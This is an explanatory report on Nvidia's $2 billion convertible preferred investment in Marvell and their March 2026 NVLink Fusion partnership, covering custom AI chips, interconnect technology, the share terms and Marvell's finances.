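# Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell and the NVLink Fusion partnership of March 2026

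## Custom AI chips, the links between chips, and the two companies

On 31 March 2026 Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, announced that it had invested $2 billion in Marvell Technology, a smaller American chip designer. They also agreed to connect chips that Marvell designs to Nvidia's equipment, through a programme called NVLink Fusion, and to work together on optical data links and on mobile phone networks that run AI. Nvidia's best-known product is the GPU, a processor that it sells to anyone who wants to train or run AI models. Part of Marvell's business is helping a few very large buyers make their own processors, which they can use instead of Nvidia's.

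### Why AI chips need fast links

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer multiplies by incoming data for every word the model reads or writes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, which is more than one chip can hold. Amazon's Trainium3, an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic), has 144 gigabytes of fast memory and Microsoft's Maia 200 has 216, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Storing the trillion-parameter model would take at least seven Trainium3 chips or five Maia 200s. In practice, both companies would use more, to leave room for working data and to serve many people at once.

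When a model is divided in this way, each chip needs results from the others. For example, one step might multiply the inputs 2, 4, 1 and 3 by the weights 3, 1, 2 and 5 and add the products, giving 6 + 4 + 2 + 15 = 27. If chip A holds the first two weights and chip B holds the last two, chip A gets 10 and chip B gets 17. The next step needs 27, so neither chip can start it until the partial sums have crossed the link between them.

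A real model repeats this exchange in every layer, with thousands of sums at a time. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 160 exchanges for every new word. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the chips spend 1.6 milliseconds per word on communication. If each takes 100 microseconds, they spend 16 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 60 words a second for a single user, however fast the chips compute. The figures are illustrative, but these delays are why buyers of AI hardware care about the links almost as much as the chips.

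Data centres use two kinds of network to deal with the problem. A scale-up network joins the accelerators in one rack, or a few racks, tightly enough to share memory, and the constant exchange of partial sums stays within it. A scale-out network, usually Ethernet or its rival InfiniBand, joins many racks into a cluster. It is slower, so engineers arrange the work so that chips in different racks exchange data less often. Amazon's Trainium3 scale-up system contains 144 chips. Amazon's Indiana site had roughly 500,000 chips of the previous generation by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and only a scale-out network can connect that many.

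### What a custom chip is, and who makes it

An XPU is an AI accelerator that one customer commissions for its own use. Most customers are hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA.

Hyperscalers build their own AI chips, or XPUs, chiefly to save money. Nvidia designs a GPU to suit thousands of buyers with different needs, whereas a hyperscaler knows which models it will run and can leave out what they don't use. It also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on every chip, and it buys enough chips to spread the cost of designing one. Microsoft says its Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. Google says one of its recent TPUs costs it about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200. Both figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, are the companies'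 claims about their own products, so they are better evidence of why hyperscalers build XPUs than of how much they save.

All of these companies still buy from Nvidia. Meta expanded its orders in February 2026, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company will keep buying Nvidia and AMD chips alongside Maia. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware still put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%. It also cited a projection that custom chip shipments would grow 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for GPUs on general sale.

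A hyperscaler relies on a design house to turn its idea into a working chip. *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026), from Futurum, an analyst firm that does business with many of the technology companies it covers, describes the usual division of labour. The customer keeps control of the architecture, meaning what the chip computes and how. The design house adds the parts that take years to get right: the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed (SerDes), the connections to stacks of fast memory, and the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one device.

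Marvell owns no chip factories. According to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, independent foundries make its chips, and subcontractors, mainly in Asia and Canada, package and test them. Marvell typically places firm orders up to 26 weeks before delivery, sometimes before the customer has placed a binding order. It also expects customers to contribute to one-off engineering costs, and lists their failure to do so among its business risks. The Next Platform's *Marvell is saved by the AI boom but every deal is tough* (2025) calls all this "chip shepherding".

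Broadcom is by far the largest design house. It has worked on Google's TPUs since 2014 and has confirmed six XPU customers. Its AI chips, including networking chips, brought in $8.4 billion in the quarter that ended around the start of February 2026, while Marvell's custom chips brought in $1.5 billion in a whole year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the two companies share roughly 95% of the market for co-designing such chips, which seems high given that Taiwan's Alchip and MediaTek also compete for the work. Design houses can easily lose customers because a hyperscaler can give the work to another company each time it designs a new generation, as Futurum points out about Google.

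### Marvell before the deal

Marvell (2026) reported revenue of $8.195 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 January 2026. That was 42% more than the year before. Data centres accounted for $6.1 billion, or 74% of the total, up from 40% two years earlier. The remaining $2.1 billion came from older businesses, including chips for office networks and mobile base stations.

Marvell earns more from optical interconnect, the chips that let computers send data through glass fibre, than from the custom chips that drew the press's interest. Matt Murphy, its chairman and chief executive, told shareholders in Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that optical interconnect made up roughly half of data centre revenue and custom silicon about a quarter. The central optical product is the optical DSP, a signal-processing chip in the module at the end of a fibre, which cleans up the incoming signal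 and recovers the data. Copper wire is cheaper over short distances but loses too much signal over longer ones, so a growing cluster needs more of these modules, regardless of who made its accelerators.

Marvell (2026) gave more detail on its results call of 5 March, less than four weeks before the Nvidia announcement. Custom revenue, which had been zero a few years earlier, had doubled to $1.5 billion. Revenue from data centre switches, which direct traffic between machines, had passed $300 million. All of it came from scale-out networks, so Marvell had yet to earn anything from a scale-up switch. Murphy forecast growth of more than 50% in interconnect and more than 20% in custom chips for the year ahead. He expected custom revenue to at least double the year after, once a new XPU for a large customer went into mass production.

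He did not say which customer. Marvell rarely names its customers, and its annual report does not identify the direct customer that accounted for 14% of revenue or the distributor that accounted for 37%. Marvell has said that it is working on 18 custom projects, 12 of them for the four major hyperscalers. Only three of those 12 are XPUs. The other nine are what Marvell calls "XPU attach", smaller chips that sit around an accelerator and handle jobs such as networking or extra memory. A company can therefore buy custom chips from Marvell without Marvell working on its main AI processor, a distinction that much of the coverage blurs.

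Marvell had publicly confirmed Amazon as a custom-chip customer well before the Nvidia deal. In December 2024 Marvell (2024) announced a five-year agreement with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, covering "custom AI products" as well as optical DSPs and switches. The head of Amazon Web Services was quoted in the press release. Neither company mentioned Trainium, and the link to that chip comes from the trade press. The Next Platform wrote in June 2025 that Marvell's data centre business dominated its results largely because of Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. "Largely" is hard to defend, because custom chips of every kind brought in only about a quarter of data centre revenue by Murphy's breakdown.

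The evidence for Microsoft is weaker. heise online's *Microsoft Azure*, a German article on Maia 200, reports that industry insiders assume Marvell had a role in the chip. Marvell announced in October 2024 that it had worked with Meta on a custom network interface chip, which connects a server to the network. This confirmed Meta as a customer, but not for an accelerator. In December 2024, *Marvell's AI Momentum Bolstered by Design Wins, New Contracts*, a note by Bloomberg Intelligence analysts Sobhani and Hernandez Tejada (2024), listed Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the hyperscalers that had given Marvell contracts or chosen its designs. Marvell posted the note on its website, which suggests that it did not dispute the list, but this does not confirm its role in any particular chip.

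Google, like Microsoft, was only a reported Marvell customer when Nvidia invested. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership* (2026) listed Google among Marvell's clients on the day of the announcement. Marvell confirmed the relationship in August in a notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2026), about a 29 July agreement to develop custom chips that work alongside Google's TPUs. Marvell called this an "expanded partnership", so the two companies had presumably worked together before, but it didn't say when.

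There was also some doubt about whether Marvell was keeping its existing customers. Investing.com's *Marvell stock falls on Microsoft-Broadcom talks and Amazon design loss fears* (2025) reports that Marvell's shares fell 6% one day in December 2025. The Information had reported that Microsoft was talking to Broadcom about future chips, and Benchmark analyst Cody Acree had said he was highly confident that Amazon had given the design of Trainium 3 and 4 to Alchip. Murphy denied losing any business with Microsoft or Amazon, according to Barchart's *Marvell's CEO says the company didn't lose any orders*, which implies that Marvell did have business with Microsoft. On the March call, he added that Marvell held purchase orders covering its full-year forecast for the next generation of its lead XPU. If that XPU is Trainium, which Marvell has not said, Acree was wrong or at least premature.

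### Nvidia, NVLink and UALink

Nvidia has long sold more than GPUs. It also designs general-purpose processors (the current line is called Vera), network cards, switches, and chips that take over networking and storage tasks from the main processor. It combines these products into complete racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors, and the switches that connect them. Nvidia may therefore lose much more than GPU sales when a hyperscaler installs its own XPUs, but it also has many other products it could sell to XPU owners.

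NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary scale-up link, and until recently Nvidia kept it almost entirely for its own chips. NVLink Fusion, launched in May 2025, lets other companies' chips connect to it. UALink is an open industry standard for the same job. Tom's Hardware names AMD, Intel and Broadcom as its backers, and Marvell was also developing UALink switches when Nvidia invested. A hyperscaler can also use neither. Microsoft's *Maia 200* says the company built the chip's scale-up network on standard Ethernet.

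### The puzzle

When Amazon or Microsoft uses an XPU, it needs fewer GPUs. Nvidia still invested $2 billion in Marvell, whose custom-chip business exists largely to make that substitution possible. A Tom's Hardware headline overstated the rivalry by calling Marvell one of Nvidia's biggest competitors. Custom chips were about 18% of Marvell's revenue, Marvell sells no general-purpose rival to the GPU, and its optical business gains when anyone builds a large cluster, including Nvidia's customers. But the custom business was the part Murphy expected to double, and Nvidia could have bought optical chips from Marvell without buying its shares.

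Observers have offered four explanations for the partnership, and more than one may be true. Nvidia and Marvell say it gives chip buyers more choice, since a hyperscaler could combine its own XPU with whichever Nvidia parts it wanted. Tom's Hardware took nearly the opposite view, that the arrangement keeps custom chips dependent on Nvidia, because every NVLink Fusion system must contain at least one Nvidia product. A third possible explanation is that Nvidia mainly wanted Marvell's optical technology, which it will need as scale-up networks outgrow the reach of copper. Finally, Nvidia may be using its cash to tie important suppliers to itself. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026) noted that Nvidia had put $4 billion into two other makers of optical equipment, Lumentum and Coherent, only a few weeks before.

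## What was announced and the terms of the $2 billion

Nvidia and Marvell announced the deal in a short joint press release that was almost entirely about technology (Marvell, 2026). They mentioned the $2 billion investment in one sentence, without giving any terms.

Under the partnership, Marvell will supply custom XPUs and what the companies called "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking". Nvidia will supply most of the rest of the rack, including its Vera processors, network cards, switches and NVLink connections. The companies said customers' XPUs would work with Nvidia's GPUs, its LPUs (chips specialised for running language models) and its networking and storage products. A hyperscaler could then run its own XPUs beside Nvidia's GPUs without maintaining two sets of supporting equipment.

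Marvell and Nvidia will also work together on silicon photonics and other optical links. They did not say which company would design which part, or whether Nvidia would buy optical products from Marvell as a result.

Finally, the companies want to use Nvidia's Aerial platform to turn mobile phone networks into AI infrastructure, on 5G and later 6G. Aerial is built for AI-RAN, meaning mobile radio networks whose computers handle both radio signals and AI work. Marvell is a plausible partner because it already sells chips for base stations, but neither company said what Marvell would contribute.

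The chief executives stressed different parts of the deal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia talked about customers using Nvidia's ecosystem to build "specialized AI compute". Murphy began with connectivity and optics and listed custom silicon last among Marvell's contributions, an order that fits where Marvell earns its money. The same day, SiliconANGLE called Marvell's custom-chip unit the first focus of the partnership. That reading is fair, since the press release puts NVLink Fusion first, but the companies did not set an order for the work.

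### What was new since May 2025

Marvell (2025) had already announced on 18 May 2025, ten months before the new deal, that it would offer NVLink Fusion to its custom-chip customers. It promised them "greater flexibility and choice in developing next-generation AI infrastructure". In 2026 the companies promised "greater choice and flexibility" in almost the same sentence. Murphy called the new deal an "expanded partnership", which is more accurate than the headline's description of Marvell joining forces with Nvidia "through NVLink Fusion".

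The 2025 announcement had already covered custom XPUs that connect to NVLink and the plan to install them in Nvidia's racks with Nvidia's networking. It also gave more technical detail than the 2026 announcement. Marvell described the core of NVLink Fusion as a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that shares a package with other chips, and said it could carry up to 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The companies gave no speeds in 2026. They also did not name a customer that had taken up the 2025 offer, but Marvell rarely names customers, so this is weak evidence that nobody had.

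The equity investment and the AI-RAN work were new in 2026. Silicon photonics became a joint project, having appeared in 2025 only in a long list of Marvell's own technologies. Marvell's role in 2025 was to design XPUs that would use Nvidia's links. In 2026 it also agreed to supply part of the scale-up network, though it had not yet earned any revenue from scale-up switches. This commitment is harder to judge because the companies did not say whether Marvell would supply switches, chips that sit beside the XPU, or optical links.

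The two chief executives spoke for the companies in 2026, whereas a Marvell business-unit head and an Nvidia director had done so in 2025.

### What Nvidia bought

Marvell sold Nvidia 2,000,000 shares of Series A convertible preferred stock for $1,000 each, in cash. Because the sale was private, Marvell did not have to register the shares for public sale. The terms of the investment come from a notice Marvell filed with the US securities regulator on 31 March and from its *Certificate of Designation of Preferences, Rights and Limitations* (2026), the legal document that created the shares.

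Convertible preferred stock is a separate class of share that the holder can exchange for common shares at a set price. Each of Nvidia's converts into 10.8890 common shares:

- 2,000,000 × 10.8890 = 21,778,000 common shares, the maximum at the initial ratio
- $1,000 ÷ 10.8890 = about $91.84 per common share, the conversion price (Marvell gives it as approximately $91.8355)

Marvell had 874.3 million common shares on 4 March. If Nvidia converted all its preferred shares into 21.8 million common shares, it would own 2.4% of the resulting 896.1 million.

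Nvidia's preferred stock has no fixed dividend and no right to repayment before common shareholders if Marvell is sold or closes down, although preferred stock usually carries advantages like these. Nvidia also can't make Marvell buy the shares back. If another company bought Marvell for $50 a share, a conventional preferred shareholder would typically collect its full $2 billion before common shareholders received anything. Nvidia would collect $50 for each of its 21.8 million as-converted shares, or $1.09 billion, and lose almost half its money.

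Dividends work the same way. Marvell pays common shareholders $0.06 a share each quarter, which gives Nvidia about $1.3 million a quarter, or $5.2 million a year. That is roughly 0.26% of its $2 billion investment, so Nvidia can't have invested for the income. Marvell's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on 2 May, confirms the $1.3 million. In that filing, Marvell accounts for the preferred stock as a second class of common stock, on the grounds that it has no material preference over common shares and differs only in its voting rights.

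The ratio of 10.8890 changes if Marvell splits its shares or pays a dividend in shares, so that Nvidia keeps the same proportion of the company. The certificate gives Nvidia no extra shares if Marvell later sells new stock, even at a lower price. Investors in private companies often demand protection against such lower-priced sales. The ratio can also change under section 5.16 of the purchase agreement, but Marvell did not attach that agreement to its notice.

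Nvidia votes with common shareholders, on an as-converted basis, on everything except the election of directors. It can also block changes that would harm the rights of its class of shares. Neither document gives it a seat on Marvell's board.

Nvidia does not seem to have voted at Marvell's annual meeting on 25 June. Marvell reported the same total, 710,472,745 votes, for every item, including the election of directors. If Nvidia had voted on executive pay, the choice of auditor or a shareholder proposal for an independent chairman, the totals for those items should have been 21.8 million higher than the total for directors. Marvell may have left the preferred votes out of its count, but the simpler explanation is that Nvidia did not vote. Its votes could not have changed any result, since even the closest, the advisory vote on executive pay, passed by 69 million.

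### Why the sale could close before any antitrust review

Nvidia paid for and received its shares on the day of the announcement, but it may need antitrust clearance before converting them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify US antitrust authorities before a large purchase of voting securities or assets and then wait, normally for 30 days.

The rules under the Act define a voting security as one that lets its holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion. Nvidia's preferred stock meets that definition because it can convert into common stock. But the rules exempt the purchase of convertible securities that carry no present vote for directors, and treat the later conversion as the acquisition that may need a filing. Votes on pay, auditors or mergers don't affect the exemption, so Nvidia could hold those votes and still close the same day, as long as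 it gave up its vote for directors.

Marvell has not explained why it structured the shares this way, but they fit the exemption closely. Under the certificate, Nvidia can't choose to convert until any waiting period has ended. The certificate qualifies this with "if applicable", so Nvidia may not have to file at all. The Act also exempts holdings of up to 10% bought solely as an investment, though a company that is also a commercial partner might struggle to qualify.

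Nvidia can sell its preferred shares without converting them first. If the buyer is Marvell or an unaffiliated party, the shares automatically convert to common stock just before the sale closes. If the sale falls through and the common shares remain unsold for two business days, they convert back to preferred stock. This stops Nvidia from arranging a sale just to get common shares, and the right to vote for directors, without waiting for the authorities.

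Nvidia had converted none of its preferred stock by 2 May, according to Marvell's quarterly report. In its August results, Marvell (2026) still calculated earnings separately for that stock, so Nvidia presumably held at least some of it during that quarter.

### The share price and the value of the stake

Marvell has not said how the companies set the price of $91.8355. The four decimal places suggest an average of recent market prices, a common method, rather than a negotiated figure.

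Nvidia paid 7% less per share than Marvell's reported close of $99.05 on 31 March, but by then investors had already responded to the news. A more useful comparison is Marvell's purchase of Celestial AI, an optical networking company, on 2 February. Marvell paid partly with 24.5 million shares that it valued at $1,929 million, or about $79 each. Nvidia paid 17% more than that two months later.

Marvell's shares kept rising. Webull's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Is Up 19.9% After NVIDIA's US$2 Billion Preferred Investment* (2026), which also covered Marvell's April bond sale, put the gain at about a fifth. Marvell's purchases of its own shares give a rough idea of the later price. Between the start of its second quarter in May and 26 May, it paid $200 million for 1.1 million shares, an average of about $182 each, or nearly double Nvidia's price.

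The higher share price helped push up Marvell's estimate of what it would owe Celestial's former owners, from $316 million to $648 million in three months. Marvell had promised them up to 22.4 million more shares, plus cash, if the business met revenue targets. Marvell's net income for the quarter was only $34.5 million. In April it took out a $300 million contract to protect itself against further rises in its share price.

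The later gains in Marvell's shares were not all due to Nvidia. On 27 May Marvell (2026) raised its revenue forecasts for that fiscal year and the next, citing exceptional AI-related orders for optical products, switches and custom chips. The shares had risen to $281.26 by the close on 25 June, then fell the next day (Garza, 2026, *Marvell Technology (NASDAQ:MRVL) Shares Down 5.2%*). They were at $235.05 just after Marvell's August results, according to Webull.

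At the end of October, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts. Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) investor relations material* (2026) gives the price as 4.5 Marvell shares, worth $1,132, for each Lumentum share, which implies a Marvell share price of about $251.56. Marvell's shares then fell 49% in the month to 20 November. *Marvell Just Plummeted 49% in a Month as Tech-Sector Collateral Damage Continues* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the fall to a rout in technology stocks, made worse by the Lumentum deal and rumours about Google's chips. *Marvell Falls 6% Despite Raised Outlook as Jefferies Cuts Price Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the shares were trading at $143.90 on the morning of 2 December, the day after Marvell's next results.

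Multiplying each price by 21,778,000 gives the value of Nvidia's stake:

| Date in 2026 | Price per common share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, conversion price | $91.84 | $2.00 billion |
| 31 March, reported close | $99.05 | $2.16 billion |
| 25 June, close | $281.26 | $6.13 billion |
| Late August, just after results | $235.05 | $5.12 billion |
| 28 October, implied by the Lumentum terms | $251.56 | $5.48 billion |
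| 2 December, morning trading | $143.90 | $3.13 billion |

In December the stake was worth about half its June value, but still 57% more than Nvidia paid. These are paper values, and selling 21.8 million shares might not bring the full market price.

Marvell's purchase of Lumentum would also reduce Nvidia's stake from 2.4% to about 1.6%, because Marvell is paying entirely in new shares and its existing shareholders would keep 67% of the combined company. Nvidia's separate investment in Lumentum might offset some of that reduction. The preferred stock would stay in place, because Marvell's shareholders would keep a majority and the deal therefore would not count as a sale of Marvell under the certificate. Marvell expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2027.

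### Marvell's cash and the April bond sale

Marvell did not say what it would do with the $2 billion, and it was not short of money. It had $2.6 billion in cash at the end of January, generated another $639 million from its operations in the following quarter, and had an unused credit line of $1.5 billion. It spent $1.27 billion in cash on acquisitions in that quarter, net of cash acquired, mostly on Celestial and the switch-chip maker XConn.

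Marvell could also borrow easily. On 15 April it sold $1 billion of ten-year bonds at 5.3% interest and repaid $500 million of older bonds that fell due the same day. Nvidia's money and the new bonds helped bring Marvell's cash to $3.8 billion at the end of the quarter. Spare cash would have helped later in May, when Marvell committed $870 million in deposits to reserve manufacturing capacity.

Borrowing $2 billion at 5.3% would have cost Marvell $106 million a year in interest, compared with the $5.2 million it pays Nvidia in dividends. For the lower payments, its other shareholders gave up 2.4% of the company at a price that was less than a third of the market price by June.

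Marvell also spent $200 million buying back 1.4 million of its own shares in the quarter of the Nvidia deal, at an average price of about $143. Companies often do this to offset the shares they give to employees. But a company that badly needed cash would be unlikely to sell stock at $92 and buy it back at $143 in the same quarter, so the investment needs an explanation other than Marvell's finances.

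### What the companies did not disclose

Outsiders know a good deal about the shares but very little about the commercial agreement. Neither company has said whether Marvell or its customers pay a licence fee to use NVLink, or how much. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether an XPU with NVLink would be cheaper than one that uses an open standard. The companies also gave no sales volumes or minimum purchases, so it is unclear whether Nvidia promised to buy anything from Marvell.

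Nvidia and Marvell also did not say whether any part of the partnership is exclusive. An exclusive arrangement could restrict Marvell's work on UALink, the rival to NVLink, or stop Nvidia from making similar agreements with other design houses. The companies named no product, customer or date for the work on XPUs, optical links or phone networks.

Marvell's notice to investors has no entry under Item 1.01, the heading for material agreements outside the ordinary course of business. This omission is poor evidence that the partnership was minor or that the companies had not yet signed a detailed contract, because Marvell did not list the $2 billion share sale under that heading either.

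The purchase agreement may also bar Nvidia from selling the shares for a set period or from increasing its holding without Marvell's consent, as agreements with such investors often do. Marvell has not said whether Nvidia accepted either restriction. By June, Nvidia had a paper profit of more than $4 billion, which it might have wanted to collect by selling shares.

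## How a custom chip joins an Nvidia rack, and who supplies each part

NVLink Fusion lets another company's chip replace Nvidia's GPU or CPU in an Nvidia rack, while most of the rack stays the same. The CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators.

Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), a set of slides for network engineers, gives the layout of the GB300 NVL72. The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays, each with two NVLink switch chips. Copper cables join the compute trays to the switch trays. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one for each switch chip, so any GPU can send data to any other through a single switch chip.

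### How an XPU gets an NVLink port

Nvidia supplies a chiplet that already contains the NVLink circuits, so the designer of an XPU does not have to build them. The designer places the chiplet in the same package as the compute die, the XPU's main piece of silicon. The two connect through UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard for joining pieces of silicon inside a package. Nvidia had finished designing the chiplet by May 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025).

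Suppose XPU A needs a number from XPU B's memory. In the design that Nvidia describes, the request travels like this:

1. A processing unit on XPU A issues a read for an address in XPU B's memory.
2. The request passes through XPU A's internal wiring to the UCIe port and crosses to the NVLink chiplet. It uses a format similar to CHI, which the chip designer Arm developed for traffic between processors and memory.
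3. The chiplet translates the request into NVLink's own format and sends it over copper to one of the switches.
4. The switch forwards it to XPU B's chiplet, which translates it back.
5. The number returns from XPU B's memory by the same kind of route.

When engineers say that accelerators share memory, they mean that each XPU keeps its own memory but can also read from and write to the others' memory without a CPU copying the data. The simpler design gives this access only to DMA engines, which are circuits that copy blocks of data in the background. A more ambitious design gives it to the processing units, so that a program can use a number in another XPU's memory much as it would a local one. NVLink also supports atomic operations, which read and change a number in one step so that two XPUs can't overwrite each other's changes.

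The switches can also do some of the arithmetic. When chips need the total of their partial sums, they ordinarily send their figures to each other and each chip does the addition. This takes far more traffic with 72 chips than with two, because each chip's total depends on the other 71. Nvidia's switches can add the partial sums as they arrive and send the total back to every chip, so each chip sends only one figure and receives only one.

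The customer still has to write a lot of software, including a driver for its XPU. Nvidia provides NCCL, the library that schedules this traffic on Nvidia's GPUs, with a layer that adapts it to other companies' chips.

Everything specific to NVLink sits inside the chiplet, so in principle a customer could keep its compute die and pair it with a different chiplet for another network. Nvidia promotes UCIe as leaving customers free to choose other options later. Switching may be harder in practice, because Nvidia describes the format that crosses the UCIe link as "optimized for NVLink". A replacement chiplet would have to accept that format, or the customer would have to change its die.

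### How a CPU joins

A CPU uses a different connection, NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip), which links it directly to the accelerator beside it, bypassing the switches. Nvidia licenses the circuit design for this connection, and the CPU's maker builds it into its own chip. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* describes all of NVLink Fusion as this kind of licensed design. That description fits CPUs better than XPUs, whose designers get a physical chiplet for the main NVLink connection.

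NVLink-C2C lets a CPU and a GPU access all of each other's memory. A GPU that has filled its own fast memory can keep data in the CPU's memory and read it directly. When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion, it said the link carried 900 gigabytes per second in the Grace CPU generation.

An XPU can also include NVLink-C2C to connect to a CPU, instead of using PCIe, the standard way of attaching devices to a processor. Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* says NVLink-C2C is up to six times as energy efficient as PCIe, but does not describe the test.

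### Which configuration the Marvell deal concerns

Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion with two configurations, one of which pairs another company's CPU with Nvidia's GPUs. Fujitsu and Qualcomm signed up for this configuration in May 2025. The Japanese research institute RIKEN plans to use a Fujitsu CPU in its FugakuNEXT supercomputer, where NVLink Fusion could connect that CPU to Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia still sells the GPUs in such a system, and the customer can run software written for them.

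The Marvell deal concerns the other configuration, which pairs a custom XPU with an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia (2025) listed Marvell among the companies that would help create custom AI chips, alongside MediaTek, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence. The division of work in March 2026 was consistent with that role, with Marvell providing XPUs and Nvidia providing Vera CPUs. Only the phone-network project looks more like the CPU configuration, since Marvell plans to make its base station processors work directly with Nvidia's GPUs.

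A customer can also replace both chips, as Amazon intends to do with Trainium4, its next accelerator. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that Amazon was designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink 6 and MGX, Nvidia's rack design, alongside Amazon's own Graviton CPUs and network adapters. Marvell has not confirmed any role in Trainium4, so the announcement is not evidence that Marvell has designed an XPU with an NVLink port.

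Smaller companies have adopted the XPU configuration too. The chip company d-Matrix will use it to link its Raptor accelerators, Holloway (2026) reports in *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers*. The Korean companies Rebellions and SK Telecom plan to connect their own accelerators, according to Schilling in *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion*.

It is less clear whether XPUs and GPUs can share one rack. Nvidia's product page describes XPU racks standing near Nvidia GPU racks and using the same kind of power supply, cooling and scale-out network. In its 2025 slides, Nvidia labelled each accelerator position "Rubin/XPU" (Rubin is its current GPU), which could mean that a rack holds only one kind of chip or that it can hold both. Murphy has said that hyperscalers will be able to "mix and match" custom and general-purpose chips. The mixing that Nvidia has documented is between racks, with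 the two kinds of chip exchanging data over the slower scale-out network.

### Who supplies each part

Marvell and Nvidia divided the work as follows in March 2026. The companies did not define the two entries in quotation marks.

| Part | Supplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Custom XPU | Marvell, with the customer | Does the AI arithmetic in place of a GPU |
| "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking" | Marvell | Presumably helps carry data between XPUs in a rack |
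| Vera CPU | Nvidia | Runs the operating system and hands work to the XPUs |
| ConnectX network card | Nvidia | Connects the XPUs to other racks |
| BlueField processor | Nvidia | Takes storage, security and networking tasks off the CPU |
| NVLink interconnect | Nvidia | Connects the XPUs within the rack |
| Spectrum-X switch | Nvidia | Directs Ethernet traffic between racks |
| "Rack-scale AI compute" | Nvidia | Probably Nvidia's rack design, its GPU racks or both |

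Customers don't have to use every part Nvidia supplies. Nvidia says its racks will work with any network card or scale-out switch, and Amazon is using its own. But the XPU configuration needs the NVLink chiplet and switches, which are enough to meet the rule that every NVLink Fusion system include an Nvidia product.

Nvidia has also begun to offer NVHBM, a part that goes inside the XPU's package. It is a custom base layer for the stacks of fast memory next to the compute die. Nvidia claims it provides up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than the HBM4e standard and takes up less of the die. Marvell advertised its own custom memory when it joined NVLink Fusion in 2025, so the two partners may compete for that part of a customer's chip.

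### How fast the links are

The current generation, NVLink 6, carries 3.6 terabytes per second for each XPU, according to Nvidia's product page. That figure counts both directions, so an XPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second while it receives another 1.8. A rack of 72 XPUs therefore has about 260 terabytes per second in total. The per-XPU and rack figures are both double those for NVLink 5, the generation on which Marvell based its 2025 announcement.

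Scale-out links are slower, and their speeds are easy to misread because the industry counts them in bits and in one direction. GB300 racks provide 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for each GPU. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap paired NVLink 6 with the ConnectX-9 network card, which carries 1,600 gigabits (200 gigabytes) per second.

Suppose one XPU has to pass 18 gigabytes of working data to another, perhaps what a model has stored while reading a very long document. Assuming one ConnectX-9 card per XPU:

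- NVLink 6: 18 ÷ 1,800 gigabytes per second = 0.01 seconds, or 10 milliseconds
- ConnectX-9: 18 ÷ 200 gigabytes per second = 0.09 seconds, or 90 milliseconds

These are best cases, with nothing else using the link. NVLink is nine times as fast, the same ratio as a generation earlier (900 gigabytes per second against 100).

Bandwidth matters much less for small transfers. The partial sums for one word in one layer of a large model might come to 16 kilobytes. NVLink 6 could transmit that in about 9 billionths of a second and ConnectX-9 in about 80 billionths, but passing through the chips and switches along the way would typically take much longer than either. Nvidia claims that the delay between two XPUs is a third as long over NVLink as over alternatives built from off-the-shelf Ethernet equipment. Nvidia doesn't identify the equipment, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

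Nvidia estimates that doubling NVLink's bandwidth multiplies a rack's AI performance by only 1.3 to 1.4. It also advertises up to three times the performance from connecting 72 accelerators, but that figure compares a group of 72 GPUs with groups of eight, all connected by NVLink. The comparison is a good argument for large scale-up networks, but it doesn't show that NVLink would outperform a rival network of the same size. Some rival systems already connect more than 72 chips, including Amazon's Trainium3 system, which connects 144. Nvidia's roadmap extends to 1,152.

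### What Marvell's "scale-up networking" could be

On Marvell's results call of 27 May 2026, Murphy told investors that NVLink Fusion would allow the company to build "custom chips and networking semiconductors" that work with Nvidia's equipment, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript*. Marvell therefore has some kind of networking chip in mind in addition to XPUs, but whether that is a switch, a retimer, a chiplet or an optical part can only be inferred.

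Most of the evidence suggests that Marvell will not supply an NVLink switch, though that would probably be the most lucrative part. Nvidia's 2025 slides show custom alternatives for the accelerator, CPU, network cards and scale-out switches in an NVLink Fusion rack, but none for the NVLink switch. The March announcement also listed "NVLink interconnect" among Nvidia's contributions. In May, Murphy said that Marvell would cover two other scale-up standards, UALink and the Ethernet-based ESUN, with switches it had developed itself, and NVLink through its partnership with Nvidia. He probably would not have drawn that distinction if Marvell were developing its own NVLink switch.

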